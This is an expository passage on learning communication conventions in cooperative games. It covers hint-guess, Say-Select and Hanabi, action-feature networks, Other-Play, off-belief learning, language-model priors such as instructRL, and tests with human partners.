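Putting the actions into the input raised the overall cross-play score only to 0.37, which a guesser could get without looking at the hint. But that average combines two kinds of runs. In some, the hinter learned to show the card most like the target, and the guesser learned to pick the card most like the hint. In the others, both learned to choose the card with the *least* in common. Agents coordinated well with partners from the same group, but scored close to zero with partners from the other group. That is worse than chance, because the guesser avoids the card that a hinter from the other group is indicating. If the runs split evenly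 between the groups, half of all pairings would score about 0.74 and the other half about 0, which gives the reported average.

The dissimilar group probably scored lower because its code is more ambiguous. For any card, one of the nine kinds matches it exactly, four share one feature with it, and four share none, so several cards often tie for least similar.

Hinters from the similar group always gave the expected hint in the exact match, shared feature and mutual exclusivity scenes. In the combined scene, they gave it 92% of the time in self-play and 98% in cross-play. Hinters from the dissimilar group almost never gave the expected hint, but their guessers still found the target more than 90% of the time in all four scenes.

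Ma and colleagues were surprised by the results on mutual exclusivity, which researchers had thought hard for neural networks to learn. Reward alone can explain part of these results. Once the players reliably use 1B to mean 1B, the guesser receives 3C only when the target is the other card, so it earns the reward by picking that card. The urn learners developed their second signal in much the same way. The resemblance between signal and card is needed only for the first step, where 1B comes to mean 1B.

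### When the rules favour the matching card

The results were similar with hands of three or seven cards, but changed when Ma and colleagues gave both players identical hands. Plain-network agents from separate runs then averaged 0.87 in cross-play with three cards and 0.77 with seven, although the network's design was the same.

The likely explanation is that the new rules break the symmetry between codes. A code that uses 3C to mean 1B fails whenever the players hold 1B but not 3C. Showing the target itself always works, because the hinter always has a copy of it. Codes in which a card's meaning depends on the rest of the hand could also be perfect, but the matching code is the only one that works with fixed meanings. The reward therefore favors the matching code even for the plain network.

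Agents that received actions as input still split into two groups in this version, and they averaged only 0.45 with three cards and 0.40 with seven across all seeds. The similar group scored perfectly at both hand sizes, but a designer who didn't select among runs would have done better with the plain network.

### Other-Play and off-belief learning in the same game

Ma and colleagues also trained the plain network with Other-Play and off-belief learning, using the original game with five cards each.

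Other-Play scored 0.35 in both self-play and cross-play. It relabelled the numbers and letters that the guesser saw, changing the hands and the hint in the same way. This preserved the resemblances between them, so picking the card most like the hint would still have scored far more than 0.35. The training objective allowed this intuitive code, but the plain network did not learn it. With five cards, the agents may not have communicated at all, since they scored slightly less than a guesser could by ignoring the hint. With three cards, they averaged about 0.55, compared with 0.44 for such a guesser, so the hints conveyed some information.

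Other-Play combined with the better network would also be unable to choose between the two groups. Two cards with nothing in common still have nothing in common after the relabelling, so the dissimilar code survives just as the similar one does.

Off-belief learning scored between 0.27 and 0.29 at both levels tested. Its guesser starts by assuming that the hinter chooses cards at random, and in hint-guess, as in Say-Select, a random signal carries no information. The hinter can show any card without penalty, whatever the target is, so its hints are what game theorists call cheap talk. Ma and colleagues expected this result because the method is designed to stop agents from giving meaning to such signals.

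### Playing with students

To test whether the similar group's code made sense to people, Ma and colleagues recruited ten university students. Each student wrote hints for 15 games, 150 in all, assuming that the guesser would be an ordinary person. The students then guessed from one another's hints. Agents from the similar group and plain-network agents received the same 150 hints. Nobody learned whether a guess was right, so the results reflect what the students expected from the start.

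The students averaged 0.75 with one another. Agents from the similar group averaged 0.77 with the students' hints, a difference of about three games in 150. These agents picked the same card as the human guesser in 80.7% of games, compared with 40.7% for the plain network, whose score was barely better than random guessing. Human guessers understood some students' hints less than half the time and others' more than 90% of the time, and the similar group's agents also did better with the clearer hinters.

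No student had to interpret an agent's hint, so the study tested communication in only one direction. The four scenes are indirect evidence that people would have understood most of the similar group's hints.

The students' hints also went only to agents from the similar group, which the experimenters had picked out after training. If the dissimilar agents did as badly with people as they did with the similar group, an agent from a randomly chosen run would average about 0.4. The network design had reduced a huge number of possible codes to two near mirror images, but choosing between them took human judgement.

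That judgement requires very little information, but someone still has to make it. A designer can show a 2B to a guesser that has one and see whether it picks the matching card. Choosing between two groups takes only one yes-or-no question, while identifying one code among 362,880 could take 19. The 2022 version of the work describes the design as better suited to zero-shot coordination, and the published version, *Learning Intuitive Policies Using Action Features* (Ma, Liu and colleagues, 2023), as better suited to learning intuitive policies. Both descriptions fit the similar group much better than the full set of runs.

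### Cards with numbers only

A network can use a resemblance only if the card descriptions preserve it. The main experiments used one-hot encoding, which gives each number its own digit in the description, so 1 is as different from 2 as it is from 3. Ma and colleagues compared this with sinusoidal encoding in a version of the game where each player has three cards, each with only a number from 0 to 19. Sinusoidal encoding describes each number by 200 values of sine and cosine waves with different frequencies. Nearby numbers get similar descriptions, so the network can use their order and distance.

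| Encoding | Self-play | Cross-play, all seeds | Cross-play within each group |
|---|---|---|---|
| One-hot | 0.81 | 0.36 | no groups formed |
| Sinusoidal | 0.92 | 0.52 | 0.92 and 0.93 |

With one-hot encoding, the agents could detect only exact matches. These are uncommon with twenty numbers and three cards each, so the agents fell back on arbitrary codes. Larger attention networks did not help, and cross-play scores stayed between 0.36 and 0.38.

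With sinusoidal encoding, one group learned to match the two hands in order, using the hinter's lowest card for the guesser's lowest, the middle for the middle, and the highest for the highest. The other group matched them in reverse order. When no hand contained repeats, each group followed its rule 99.9% of the time. Renumbering the hinter's cards from 19 down to 0 turns one code into the other.

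Even the "similar" code may not be the one people expect. Suppose the hinter has 1, 2 and 3, the guesser has 2, 3 and 4, and the target is 2. Matching the cards in order requires the hinter to show 1, although they have a 2. Many people would probably show the 2. They could then show 3 for 3 and, by elimination, 1 for 4, which also works perfectly. Ma and colleagues did not test the number cards with people, so nobody knows which code the students would have used.

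The same approach could be tried in Say-Select by describing Alice's numbers and the numbers on the balls in the same format. Bob's network could then detect that "1" matches ball 1. Quitting has no number, though, so Bob would still have to learn from reward that a repeated number means "quit".

### Later tests of action features

Sudhakar, Nekoei and colleagues (2025), in *A Generalist Hanabi Agent*, applied a related idea to Hanabi. Their agent, R3D2, receives both the state of the game and each possible action as text. For example, "reveal blue 2" means telling player 2 which of their cards are blue. A network that includes a pretrained language model turns each text into a list of numbers, and the value of an action is

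Q(s, a) = f(s) · g(a)

where f(s) is the list for the situation s, g(a) is the list for the action a, and the dot means multiplying them entry by entry and adding the results.

Sudhakar and colleagues cite the hint-guess work, but their formula is closer to its linear design, which scored 0.26 in cross-play, than to the design whose agents formed two groups. Unlike the hint-guess networks, their language model had already learned from ordinary text how words are related. They report that R3D2 trains only by self-play and still cooperates with agents from other runs and with agents trained by different methods. R3D2 differs from earlier Hanabi agents in its text format, language model and network design, so it is hard to tell how much the action descriptions contributed.

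In 2026, Hayler and colleagues tested language models on hint-guess. The models read the rules and chose cards without any training in the game, and they matched the students' average of 0.75. In the four scenes, the researchers paired four models with one another and recorded 12 games for each hinter in each scene. All four models always gave the expected hint in the first three scenes. In the combined scene, three of them always did, while Grok 4.1 Fast did so 75% of the time.

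None of these models behaved like the dissimilar group. Unlike the agents trained from scratch, they had learned from human writing, a source of information about which way people match cards. The four scenes had also been public since 2022 and may have been in the models' training data.

Language models did much worse when Hayler and colleagues had them write a program to play both roles. The programs sorted the cards alphabetically or relied on their positions instead of comparing the cards' features, and none used mutual exclusivity.

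## A language instruction as a prior in the Say-Select game

In hint-guess, someone had to pick out the useful agents after training. A designer who already knows which code people expect can instead describe it in a one-sentence instruction before training starts. Hu and Sadigh do this with a method called instructRL, in which a language model turns the instruction into a probability for each action in each situation. These probabilities form a prior policy, which stays fixed while the agents learn from reward and biases them towards actions that fit the instruction.

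### From a sentence to probabilities

A language model is a program trained on large amounts of text to predict what comes next. For Say-Select, Hu and Sadigh used GPT-J, an open-source model with 6 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a neural network). Bob's instruction was "I should select the same number as my partner".

The program also has to put Bob's situation and possible actions into words. It describes the situation only by Alice's latest number, although Bob's table still uses her last two. His actions become the strings "0" to "5", where "0" means quitting and the rest stand for the five balls.

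GPT-J's prompt begins with the instruction, followed by a sentence reporting Alice's number and an unfinished sentence about what Bob should therefore select, which stops just before his number. The prompt never mentions balls, rewards or the end of the game, or connects "0" with quitting.

GPT-J gives each of the six strings a probability of coming next. Suppose Alice has said "3", and the model gives "3" a probability of 0.30, "0" a probability of 0.02 and each of the other four numbers 0.045. These add up to only 0.50, because the model also gives some probability to words and symbols that are not among Bob's actions. A formula called the softmax turns the scores into probabilities that add up to 1:

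p(a) = exp[β s(a)] / Σ exp[β s(b)]

Here s(a), the score of action a, is the logarithm of the model's probability for that action, the sum runs over all six actions b, and β is a scaling factor. (Hu and Sadigh call the score the prediction loss, which has the opposite sign.) They set β to 1 in Say-Select, so the softmax divides each probability by the total. The prior in this example is therefore 0.60 for the ball Alice names, 0.04 for quitting and 0.09 for each other ball. These values are assumed for illustration.

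Alice can say only five numbers, so GPT-J completes just five texts, and the whole prior policy consists of 30 probabilities. A programmer can store these before training and doesn't need the language model after that.

### Adding the prior to Q-learning

Hu and Sadigh call the Q-learning version of their method instructQ. Bob still explores 15% of the time. Otherwise he takes the action

argmax [ Q(h, a) + λ log p(a | h) ]

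which means the action a with the highest total. Q(h, a) is the Q-value as before, and p(a | h) is the prior probability of action a after history h. The regularisation weight λ sets how much the prior counts. It was 0.25 in Say-Select, and setting it to 0 gives ordinary Q-learning. The logarithm of a probability is never above 0, so the second term works as a handicap, small for actions that fit the instruction and large for those that do not.

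The update changes to match. Each entry now moves towards the target

r + γ Q(h′, a′), where a′ = argmax [ Q(h′, b) + λ log p(b | h′) ]

The program passes back the Q-value of a′, the action that Bob would choose after h′ with the handicaps included. Ordinary Q-learning would use the highest Q-value after h′ instead. The handicaps affect the choice of a′ but are not added to the value passed back, so Bob's table still estimates points in the game, with no bonus for obeying the instruction.

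The logarithm comes from the mathematics of the KL divergence. *Aligning language models with human preferences* (2024) gives the policy that makes the best trade between reward and closeness to a prior. Applied to a single action, its formula makes the probability of each action proportional to

p(a) × exp[Q(a) / λ]

The paper compares this to Bayesian inference, with the prior as the starting belief and the reward as evidence that revises it. Taking the logarithm and multiplying by λ gives Q(a) + λ log p(a), so instructQ always takes this policy's most probable action.

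### A worked example

The table compares two moments in the game. In the first, Alice opens with "3" while Bob's own table is still at its starting value of zero. In the second, which comes later, Alice has just said "3" for the second time in a row because every ball is now worth −1. The calculations use the prior from above, λ = 0.25 and natural logarithms.

| Bob's action | Handicap, λ log p | Q at the start | Total | Q after the repeated "3" | Total |
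|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pick ball 3 | −0.13 | 0 | −0.13 | −1 | −1.13 |
| Pick any other ball | −0.60 | 0 | −0.60 | −1 | −1.60 |
| Quit | −0.80 | 0 | −0.80 | 0 | −0.80 |

At the start, the Q-values are tied and ball 3 leads every other ball by 0.47, which is enough to settle the convention. An ordinary Q-learner's first choices depend on luck, but this Bob picks the ball Alice names unless he is exploring.

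Lucky games are also unlikely to make Bob switch from ball 3 to ball 2 after hearing "3". If later values stay at 0 and the entry for ball 3 does not change, picking ball 2 would have to succeed in 32 updates in a row before its entry made up the difference. Bob rarely tries ball 2, since he picks it only when exploring. Hu and Sadigh also used batches of 64 to make the updates less noisy, so one lucky game has little effect.

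After the repeated "3", the prior is unchanged and still favours ball 3 over quitting by 0.68, because GPT-J receives only Alice's latest number. But picking ball 3 now loses a point and quitting loses nothing, so quitting's total is 0.32 higher.

### How strong the pull can be

Bob follows the prior when the Q-values are close and reward when they differ by more than a threshold that depends on λ. The figures below use the same assumed prior.

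| λ | Lead of the ball Alice names over another ball | Its lead over quitting | Lucky updates in a row needed to overtake it | Does Bob quit on a repeated number? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.02 | 0.03 | 1 | yes |
| 0.10 | 0.19 | 0.27 | 11 | yes |
| 0.25 | 0.47 | 0.68 | 32 | yes |
| 0.50 | 0.95 | 1.35 | 147 | not reliably |

At 0.01 the prior breaks the first tie, but a single success with another ball can outweigh it. Above about 0.37, the prior favors the ball over quitting by more than the one point lost on a worthless ball, so Bob picks up the ball when he should quit. Repeated losses could push the ball's value below −1 and eventually make quitting look better, but by then the team has lost points that the same-number code would have kept.

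The limit of 0.37 is 1 / log(0.60/0.04), so it depends on the ratio of the named ball's prior probability to that of quitting. If a language model gave the named ball 0.95 and quitting 0.002, the limit would drop to 0.16, and the weight that Hu and Sadigh used, λ = 0.25, would be too high. For Bob to learn to quit at that weight, the named ball can be at most about 55 times as probable as quitting under the prior. The ratio under GPT-J's prior was presumably lower than that, because Bob did learn to quit.

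A model that followed the instruction more faithfully could do more harm, because Bob would keep selecting balls forever if the instruction were taken literally. Adding a sentence about quitting would not fix this on its own, because the program would also have to include Alice's previous number in the text.

The scaling factor β has the same effect as λ in this method. Doubling β doubles the difference between any two log-probabilities, so it changes Bob's choices exactly as doubling λ would.

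### The policy-gradient version

Hu and Sadigh also combine the prior with proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a method that adjusts the probabilities of actions directly instead of deriving them from a table of values. They use this version, instructPPO, only in Hanabi. Its policy loss, the quantity that training makes as small as possible, is the average over games of

Σ { −log π(aₜ | hₜ) Aₜ + λ KL[ π(hₜ) ‖ p(hₜ) ] }

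The sum runs over the turns t of a game. The advantage Aₜ measures how much better the action at turn t is than the policy's average in that situation, so the first term makes good actions more probable. The second term grows as the policy π moves away from the prior p, so minimizing the loss keeps π close to p.

The paper also states the objective as a return to be maximised, and there it prints the wrong sign:

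J(θ) = expected reward + λ KL(π ‖ p)

where θ stands for the policy's adjustable parameters. Maximising this would reward Bob for moving away from the prior. With the assumed prior, the divergence is log(1/0.04), or 3.22, for a policy that always quits, and 0.51 for one that always picks the ball Alice names. At λ = 0.25, the policy that quits would get a bonus of 0.80 and the one that follows the instruction only 0.13. The penalty must be subtracted:

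J(θ) = expected reward − λ KL(π ‖ p)

*Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) and *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (2019) both give the standard objective with this minus sign. Hu and Sadigh cite the 2019 paper for another way to apply the pull, which is to subtract λ log(π/p) from the reward at each step, and they print that formula correctly. The plus sign in their loss is also correct, because training minimises the loss. The plus sign in the return is therefore probably a misprint that did not affect the experiments.

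The two versions can behave differently even with the same λ. A policy that best trades reward against KL divergence gives every action some probability. With the Q-values from the worked example, it would quit after a repeated number only 69% of the time and pick the worthless ball Alice named 19% of the time. *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference* (2022) observes that staying near the prior almost always means giving up some reward. InstructQ avoids this loss in Say-Select because Bob always takes the action with the highest total, except when exploring. For Hanabi, Hu and Sadigh reduce λ during training.

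### How Alice adapts to Bob

Alice receives no instruction or prior and learns by ordinary Q-learning, but she can now exploit Bob's tendency to pick the ball she names. While every entry in Bob's table is still zero, he picks that ball with probability 0.875 (0.85 from his preferred choice and 0.025 from exploration) and takes each other action with probability 0.025.

Suppose balls 1 and 5 are good. If Alice opens with "1", the team earns an average of 0.825 points from Bob's move, but if she opens with "2", it loses an average of 0.875. If Bob had no prior and still chose at random, every number would lead to the same average loss of 0.17, so Alice would have nothing to learn until chance made some of his responses more likely.

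As Alice starts to name good balls, Bob earns points by picking them, and his Q-values for those picks rise. Reward now supports the code that the prior started, so once both players have learned it, the programmer could remove the prior without losing the code.

The instruction does not cover quitting, so the players learn the signal for it from reward, as ordinary Q-learners do, but Bob's prior delays this learning. With the assumed prior, he begins to quit only when his value for picking the same ball again falls below −0.68, which takes 56 updates if later values stay at 0.

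Until then, repeating a number loses the team a point. Afterwards it doesn't, so Alice learns to repeat herself when every ball is bad. She learns not to repeat herself while a good ball remains, because that would end the game too early.

Under the same-number code, Alice can repeat her last number even though she does not observe it. She observes Bob's last action, and the ball he picked has the number she said.

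### The ten runs

Hu and Sadigh trained the pair with ten seeds, and all ten runs ended in the same-number code, in which a repeated number means "quit". The ordinary Q-learning runs that ended in other codes had the same settings, except that λ was 0.

Ten matching runs could hardly be an accident, since the rules allow at least 120 codes. But they leave some doubt about the method's reliability, because a method that reached the intuitive code only 74% of the time would still have about a 5% chance of reaching it in all ten runs.

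The result did not require a powerful language model. Hu and Sadigh say that a model of about this size cannot figure out when to quit in Say-Select, but Bob could learn that from reward. The prior was needed to choose among equally good codes, because reward does not favor any one of them.

It is less clear how much of the prior came from the instruction. *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (2022) describes components of language models that search the text for an earlier occurrence of the current word and make the word that followed it more probable. It also gives evidence that these components contribute to looser kinds of pattern completion. Alice's number is the only number in the text given to GPT-J, so a general tendency to copy could make that number more probable even without the instruction.

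Hu and Sadigh report no Say-Select run without the instruction, and none with an instruction that asks for a different code. The second test would be more informative because the instruction could favour a different ball from the one Bob would select by copying. For example, it could tell Bob to select the ball numbered one higher than the number his partner said. If Bob learned this shifted code, that would show that the instruction had directed the training.

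### Steering towards a code that someone has chosen

Because the instruction names the convention, the experiment shows that a person who wants a particular code can steer training towards it, but not that instructRL can discover which code people prefer. Hu and Sadigh had already decided that the same-number code was the intuitive one. A programmer makes much the same decision when setting up Other-Play so that each number moves together with its ball.

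Nobody tested that decision with human players in Say-Select, and Hu and Sadigh's games with people used only Hanabi. They write that the instructQ policy is clearly easier for people to coordinate with, but this is their judgement from looking at the policy. The claim is very plausible for such a simple game, and the focal-point experiments give it some support.

The language model is also unnecessary in a game this small. A programmer could get the same effect by giving Bob a bonus of 0.47 for picking the ball whose number he hears and a penalty of 0.20 for quitting. The instruction saves more work in games with too many situations for anyone to fill in a table by hand. It also lets someone who cannot program choose the convention.

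### Telling a partner the code

Hu and Sadigh argue that telling the agent which convention to learn is fair, because in most real situations people talk, or even negotiate, about how they will cooperate. Someone who wants to play Say-Select with an agent can likewise say which code it should learn. With an adaptive agent, by contrast, the person might change their own code while the agent was still working it out.

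Hanabi offers some support for this reply. The community in Fukushima and Puphal's data teaches its conventions, so by that standard it is not unusual for an agent to need to be told the code.

But people can also tell each other about unintuitive codes. If both players hear the rule before the first game, "each number means the next ball up" takes only a few more words to explain. At least ten of the 120 simple codes have a rule this short. Five shift the numbers by a fixed amount, including zero, and the other five do the same with the order reversed. For many of the remaining codes, a player would have to memorise a list of separate pairs.

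Hu and Sadigh's other premise is that people understand and coordinate with a policy better if language can summarise it concisely. This is a reason to avoid codes that take a long list to describe, but not a reason to prefer the same-number code to other concise codes. A person who has heard nothing about the same-number code would probably guess it, which is its advantage over the others.

Communication in instructRL also goes only from the person to the agent. The instruction stays fixed throughout training, and Bob cannot point out that it doesn't cover quitting. A person who later wanted the shifted code would have to retrain Bob, while two people could agree to switch with a single sentence.

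Hayler and colleagues propose a different kind of shared text, which they call a coordination-friendly definition. It states general principles of coordination without giving a code for any particular game. They tested it with language models in a game where Alice sees either a cat or a dog, and Bob has to guess which. Alice can signal by switching a light on or off, which loses no points, or remove a wall so that Bob can see the animal, which loses 5. A correct guess earns 10 points and a wrong one loses 10.

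Without the shared text, Gemini 3 Pro used "light on" for the cat, while GPT-5.2 took it to mean the dog, and each described its choice as natural. With the text, the models consistently removed the wall and earned 5 points. If both had received an instruction that "light on" means "cat", they could have used the light and earned all 10.

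## Language instructions in Hanabi and with human partners

Hanabi is a harder test of instructRL than Say-Select, and it has two opposite conventions that are easy to describe. Hu and Sadigh trained agents to follow each convention, then had people play with the agents.

Their colour instruction tells the agent to play the cards whose colour its partner just named. If the partner does anything else, the agent may give a colour hint itself. The rank instruction is the same, with "colour" and "rank" swapped.

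Neither instruction covers when to discard, how to save a card or which colour to name. If two players followed the colour instruction literally, one would hint, the other would play a hinted card, and the first would hint again. They would soon use up their eight hint tokens, with no rule for getting any back. As with quitting in Say-Select, the agents had to learn the rest from reward.

### Yes-or-no questions

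The language model was GPT-3.5, which has 175 billion parameters. As in Say-Select, it received very little information: the instruction, a sentence about the partner's last move, and a question asking whether the agent should take a particular action. An action scored 1 if the model gave "yes" a higher probability than "no", and 0 otherwise.

There are few possible questions. The partner may have done nothing yet, discarded one of five cards, played one of five cards, or given a hint. A hint names one of five colours or five ranks and indicates one of 31 possible sets of cards, so there are 310 possible hints and 321 possibilities in total. The agent's own actions have only 12 descriptions, because all colour hints share one and all rank hints share another. Hu and Sadigh therefore asked the model 321 × 12 = 3,852 questions, once, before training. They paid about US$200 for the model's answers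 over the whole project, including tuning the instructions.

The method used 0/1 scores instead of the model's exact probabilities because the probabilities contained irrelevant differences between actions. In one case under the rank instruction, the partner had indicated the cards at positions A and C. GPT-3.5 gave "yes" a probability of 4% for playing the card at B, but less than 0.01% for the card at E. The right answer was "no" for both, and both plays get the same 0/1 score.

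The resulting prior is weak. If all 20 of the agent's moves are legal and only one has a score of 1, the softmax gives that move a probability of 0.125 and each of the others 0.046. The logarithms of these probabilities differ by exactly 1, so in instructQ the favoured move starts with an advantage of λ points.

Hu and Sadigh started λ at 0.15 and halved it after every 50,000 training batches of 128 games each. In the last 50,000 of the 250,000 batches, the advantage was less than 0.01 points, enough only to decide between moves that were about equally good. In instructPPO, λ fell from 0.05 to 0.01 and stayed there for another 500,000 batches.

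### A start without conventions

Every Hanabi training run began with the same level-1 policy from off-belief learning, which interprets hints literally and plays a card only when the card is certain to be safe. This policy gives both colour and rank hints, so the agents already used both kinds when the prior began to favour one.

Hu and Sadigh trained three seeds with each method. The plain versions used the same starting policy and settings, with λ set to 0.

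| Training method | Self-play score | Cross-play between seeds |
|---|---|---|
| Plain Q-learning | 23.96 | 23.77 |
| InstructQ, colour | 23.78 | 23.77 |
| InstructQ, rank | 23.92 | about 23.8 |
| Plain PPO | 24.25 | 24.25 |
| InstructPPO, colour | 24.25 | 24.23 |
| InstructPPO, rank | 24.10 | 24.08 |

Without a language instruction, plain Q-learning agents from different seeds lost only 0.19 points when they played together. They agreed just as well as the instructed agents, so the instruction cannot explain the agreement between Hanabi seeds. The self-play agents in the Other-Play experiments, which did not start from a shared literal policy, lost more than 21 points in the same kind of test.

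Hu and Sadigh credit the starting policy with making runs more consistent. In the urn model, an extra ball or two at the start made one code more likely than the other. A complete Hanabi policy is a much stronger starting bias, and it seems to have put all the runs in the same basin of attraction, the set of starting points from which learning ends in a given convention. But in Say-Select, Bob's table started at zero and ordinary Q-learning produced different codes, so the agreement there can be attributed to the prior.

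### How the instructions changed the hints

To see what the instructions changed, Hu and Sadigh recorded which moves followed which hints in 1,000 self-play games. Plain Q-learning agents used a mixture of colour and rank hints to point out playable cards. Agents trained with an instruction relied heavily on the kind of hint it named.

After a colour hint, a player may play a card other than the one hinted, so the researchers also checked what players knew about each card they played. All the agents knew something about the card in at least 98% of plays. Agents given the colour instruction relied much more on knowing a card's colour, while those given the rank instruction relied much more on knowing its rank.

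In Hanabi, opposite instructions led to opposite conventions from the same starting point. This comparison provides the evidence that was missing in Say-Select, where the language model might have copied Alice's number. The instructions did little harm to performance in self-play, where no instructed agent averaged more than 0.18 points below its plain counterpart.

The conventions differed enough to lower scores when different kinds of agents played together. Plain Q-learning agents averaged 21.86 points with colour-instructed partners and 21.13 with rank-instructed ones, about two to three points less than each kind scored with its own kind.

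### The test with people

Ten people each played with three agents in random order. One was the plain Q-learning agent. Another was an instructQ agent trained for either the colour or the rank convention, and the player did not see its instruction. The third was the instructQ agent trained for the other convention, and the player read its instruction before playing.

The last column gives people's average score in the games they did not lose. This follows from the overall averages because a game scores 0 when the players lose all three lives.

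| Agent | Mean score (± standard error) | Games lost | Mean of the other games |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain Q-learning | 9.80 ± 3.35 | 5 of 10 | 19.6 |
| Instructed, instruction hidden | 7.80 ± 3.23 | 6 of 10 | 19.5 |
| Instructed, instruction shown | 18.70 ± 2.18 | 1 of 10 | 20.8 |

People who reached the end of the game did about equally well with all three. The instruction helped mainly by preventing lost games, because a person who has read the colour instruction knows not to name a colour when trying to *save* a card.

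Scores were 10.9 points higher on average when the instruction was shown than when it was hidden. If the games are treated as independent, that difference is about 2.8 times its standard error, which is fairly strong evidence from so few games. The plain agent scored two points higher than the agent with the hidden instruction, but that difference is less than half its standard error, so it is not evidence that either was easier to play with.

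The players' opinions fit the scores. On a seven-point scale, they gave an average of 6.00 to the statement that the agent's strategy satisfied its instruction and 6.20 to the statement that the instruction helped them work with the agent. They also found the instructed agents easier to understand, more predictable and more trustworthy when they had seen the instruction.

#### Training and being told

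The gain came when people knew the convention. The scores give no evidence that instructed training made an agent's convention easier for people to guess on their own. The condition with the hidden instruction is the relevant test of whether a convention is intuitive, and people lost six of those ten games.

The design may have made that condition look worse than it should. Because the order was random, some people had already read one instruction when they met the agent whose instruction was hidden. That agent followed the opposite convention, so they may have applied the wrong rule to it.

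The averages also combine colour and rank agents, although people may not find the two equally natural. In both collections of human games that Fukushima and Puphal analysed, the success rate of plays made right after a hint exceeded the literal odds by about twice as much for colour hints as for rank hints. In the second collection, the margins were 42.7 points for colour and 22.1 for rank. Players from that community would probably guess the colour convention more easily, and an average over both agents could hide this.

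Some agents give hints that people can use without an explanation. *The Convention Gap* (Fukushima, Xiong and Moradi Pari, 2026) reanalysed 2,040 recorded Hanabi games between people and three hand-written programs. One program, Outer, simply gave informative hints. The other two chose hints to get the person to take particular actions. Based on the literal content of the hints alone, 38–41% of the cards people played were expected to fail with each program. In fact, 34.4% failed with Outer and as few as 14.4% with the others. Two enthusiasts made over half of the plays, but the contrast with Outer also held when Fukushima and colleagues compared the same person's games with different programs.

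Hu and Sadigh's experiment also lacks a fourth condition, in which people would read a description of the plain agent's convention, such as "a hint of either kind usually means that you should play the card." If people had then scored 18 or 19 with the plain agent too, the benefit would have come entirely from telling them the convention, not from the training.

Even so, the training could be useful. An instructed agent's description is written before the agent is trained, so nobody has to study thousands of games to describe what it has learned. A plain agent's habits might also be too irregular to describe in a sentence. But these advantages concern only how easily a description can be produced. Finding out whether an instructed agent is a better partner when both agents come with a description would require the missing condition.

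### How accurate the prior has to be

Hu and Sadigh compared GPT-3.5's answers with those of a small rule-based program that applied each instruction exactly. With the wording used in the main experiments, the answers matched on all 3,852 questions. The program could therefore have replaced the language model. The benefit of using the language model was that nobody needed to write rules to train the agent.

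That wording took some tuning. Its key words were in quotation marks, and removing the marks caused one error under each instruction. A simpler version instructed the agent to play the cards whose colour the partner had named and "otherwise" to hint a colour. It produced 113 errors for colour and 110 for rank, about 3% of the answers. Nearly all the colour errors came after a rank hint, when the model sometimes accepted playing a card as if the partner had named its colour.

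These errors barely affected training. Agents trained with the original colour instruction averaged 23.80 points when paired with each other and 23.75 when paired with agents trained with the simple one. For rank, the averages were 23.77 and 23.71.

Agents with quite different conventions can still score over 21 together, so the small differences need a point of comparison. On the same measure, removing the colour prior completely lowers the score by 1.94 points, and removing the rank prior lowers it by 2.64. The errors in the simple instructions lower it by 0.05 and 0.06, or between 2% and 3% of those amounts.

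In another experiment, Hu and Sadigh flipped randomly chosen answers in an accurate prior. Cross-play scores with agents trained on the accurate version did not fall noticeably until 10–15% of the answers (roughly 400 to 600) were flipped. One reason may be that a wrong answer is worth no more than 0.15 points at the start of training, so reward can outweigh it wherever it leads to a clearly bad move.

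Both tests measure whether a faulty prior leads to the same policy as an accurate one. Neither covers a mistaken instruction, such as one describing a convention the human partner does not use.

### Adding the instruction after training

Retraining an agent for every new partner would be slow, so Hu and Sadigh instead took the trained plain Q-learning agent and added λ log p to its existing Q-values when it chose a move. They then paired it with agents trained under the matching instruction.

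| Partner | Score without the added prior | Best score with it |
|---|---|---|
| Colour-instructed | 21.86 | 22.04 |
| Rank-instructed | 21.13 | 21.30 |

The gains of less than 0.2 points appeared only for small values of λ, and finding the right value would take many games. The agent's score with a copy of itself fell steadily as λ rose.

A convention involves more than a preference for certain moves. The plain agent's Q-values estimate what will happen with a partner who hints as it does, and adding to them after training doesn't make them correct for the new partner. A small push towards colour hints during training changes what those hints come to mean for both players, and the Q-values adjust to match.

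Wu, Xue and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Teammate Adaptation with Language-assisted Progressive Intention Alignment*, present TALP, another method for adapting to a teammate without retraining. It combines language priors with the history of play to infer the teammate's intention within a single game. They report accurate inferences and better cooperation. A TALP agent updates its view of its partner as the game goes on, whereas the prior added in Hu and Sadigh's shortcut stays the same whatever the partner does.

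### Later methods that use language in training

No other group appears to have repeated the ten-person test. Later work has mostly used language for other parts of training. The textbook *An Initial Introduction to Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2024) describes a method by Zhu and colleagues for teams of robots that resembles instructRL. A language model writes both the reward function and a prior policy, and the strength of the pull towards the prior changes on a schedule during training. But the method aims to save designers from writing rewards and controllers by hand, not to choose a convention that a person has asked for.

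#### Messages with meanings fixed in advance

In *Towards Language-Augmented Multi-Agent Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Toquebiau, Jun and colleagues (2025) train agents to use messages whose meanings people chose. In one of their games, four agents hunt two prey on a grid, and each agent sees only the squares around it. A rule-based program describes in a few words what each agent sees, such as "North" for a prey to the north. The agents learn to produce and understand these descriptions while they learn to hunt.

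Agents trained on reward alone could use "North" for any direction, just as they could use "1" for any ball. Here the agents in every run copy the same descriptions, so the words mean the same thing across runs. To test this, Toquebiau and colleagues assembled teams of agents from one to four separate runs and had each kind of team play 25,000 games. Agents that had invented their own messages did clearly worse as their teammates came from more runs. Agents with the shared language declined only moderately and had the highest success rate in every kind of team.

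Some of the benefit came from learning the descriptions rather than from communicating. Among agents that could not communicate, those that had learned the descriptions outperformed those that had not, apparently because describing a scene helped them pick out what mattered in it.

The researchers also sent words to the agents by hand. When told that a prey was to the north, the agents became more likely to move north. The effect of "West" was less clear because these agents already tended to move left when they received no message. No people played with the agents, and the method requires someone to write a program that describes every situation correctly. Such a program can supply the literal meaning of "blue", but not a Hanabi convention that "blue" means "play this card", because a description of the cards doesn't include that convention.

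#### Partners written from descriptions

Researchers can also use language to create the varied partners that an adaptive agent trains with. *LLM-Assisted Semantically Diverse Teammate Generation for Efficient Multi-agent Coordination* (Li, Yuan and colleagues, 2025) argues that when partners are produced by randomisation or by mathematical measures of diversity, their behaviour has no meaning a person would recognise. Its system, SemDiv, uses a language model to describe different ways of behaving and write a reward function for each, then trains partners on those rewards.

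*PopGen* turns a description of a partner directly into a program that acts as that partner. In the cooking game Overcooked, the description might be of a cook who only carries onions to the pot. A second language model suggests corrections based on the program's performance. The adaptive agent then trains with all the programs.

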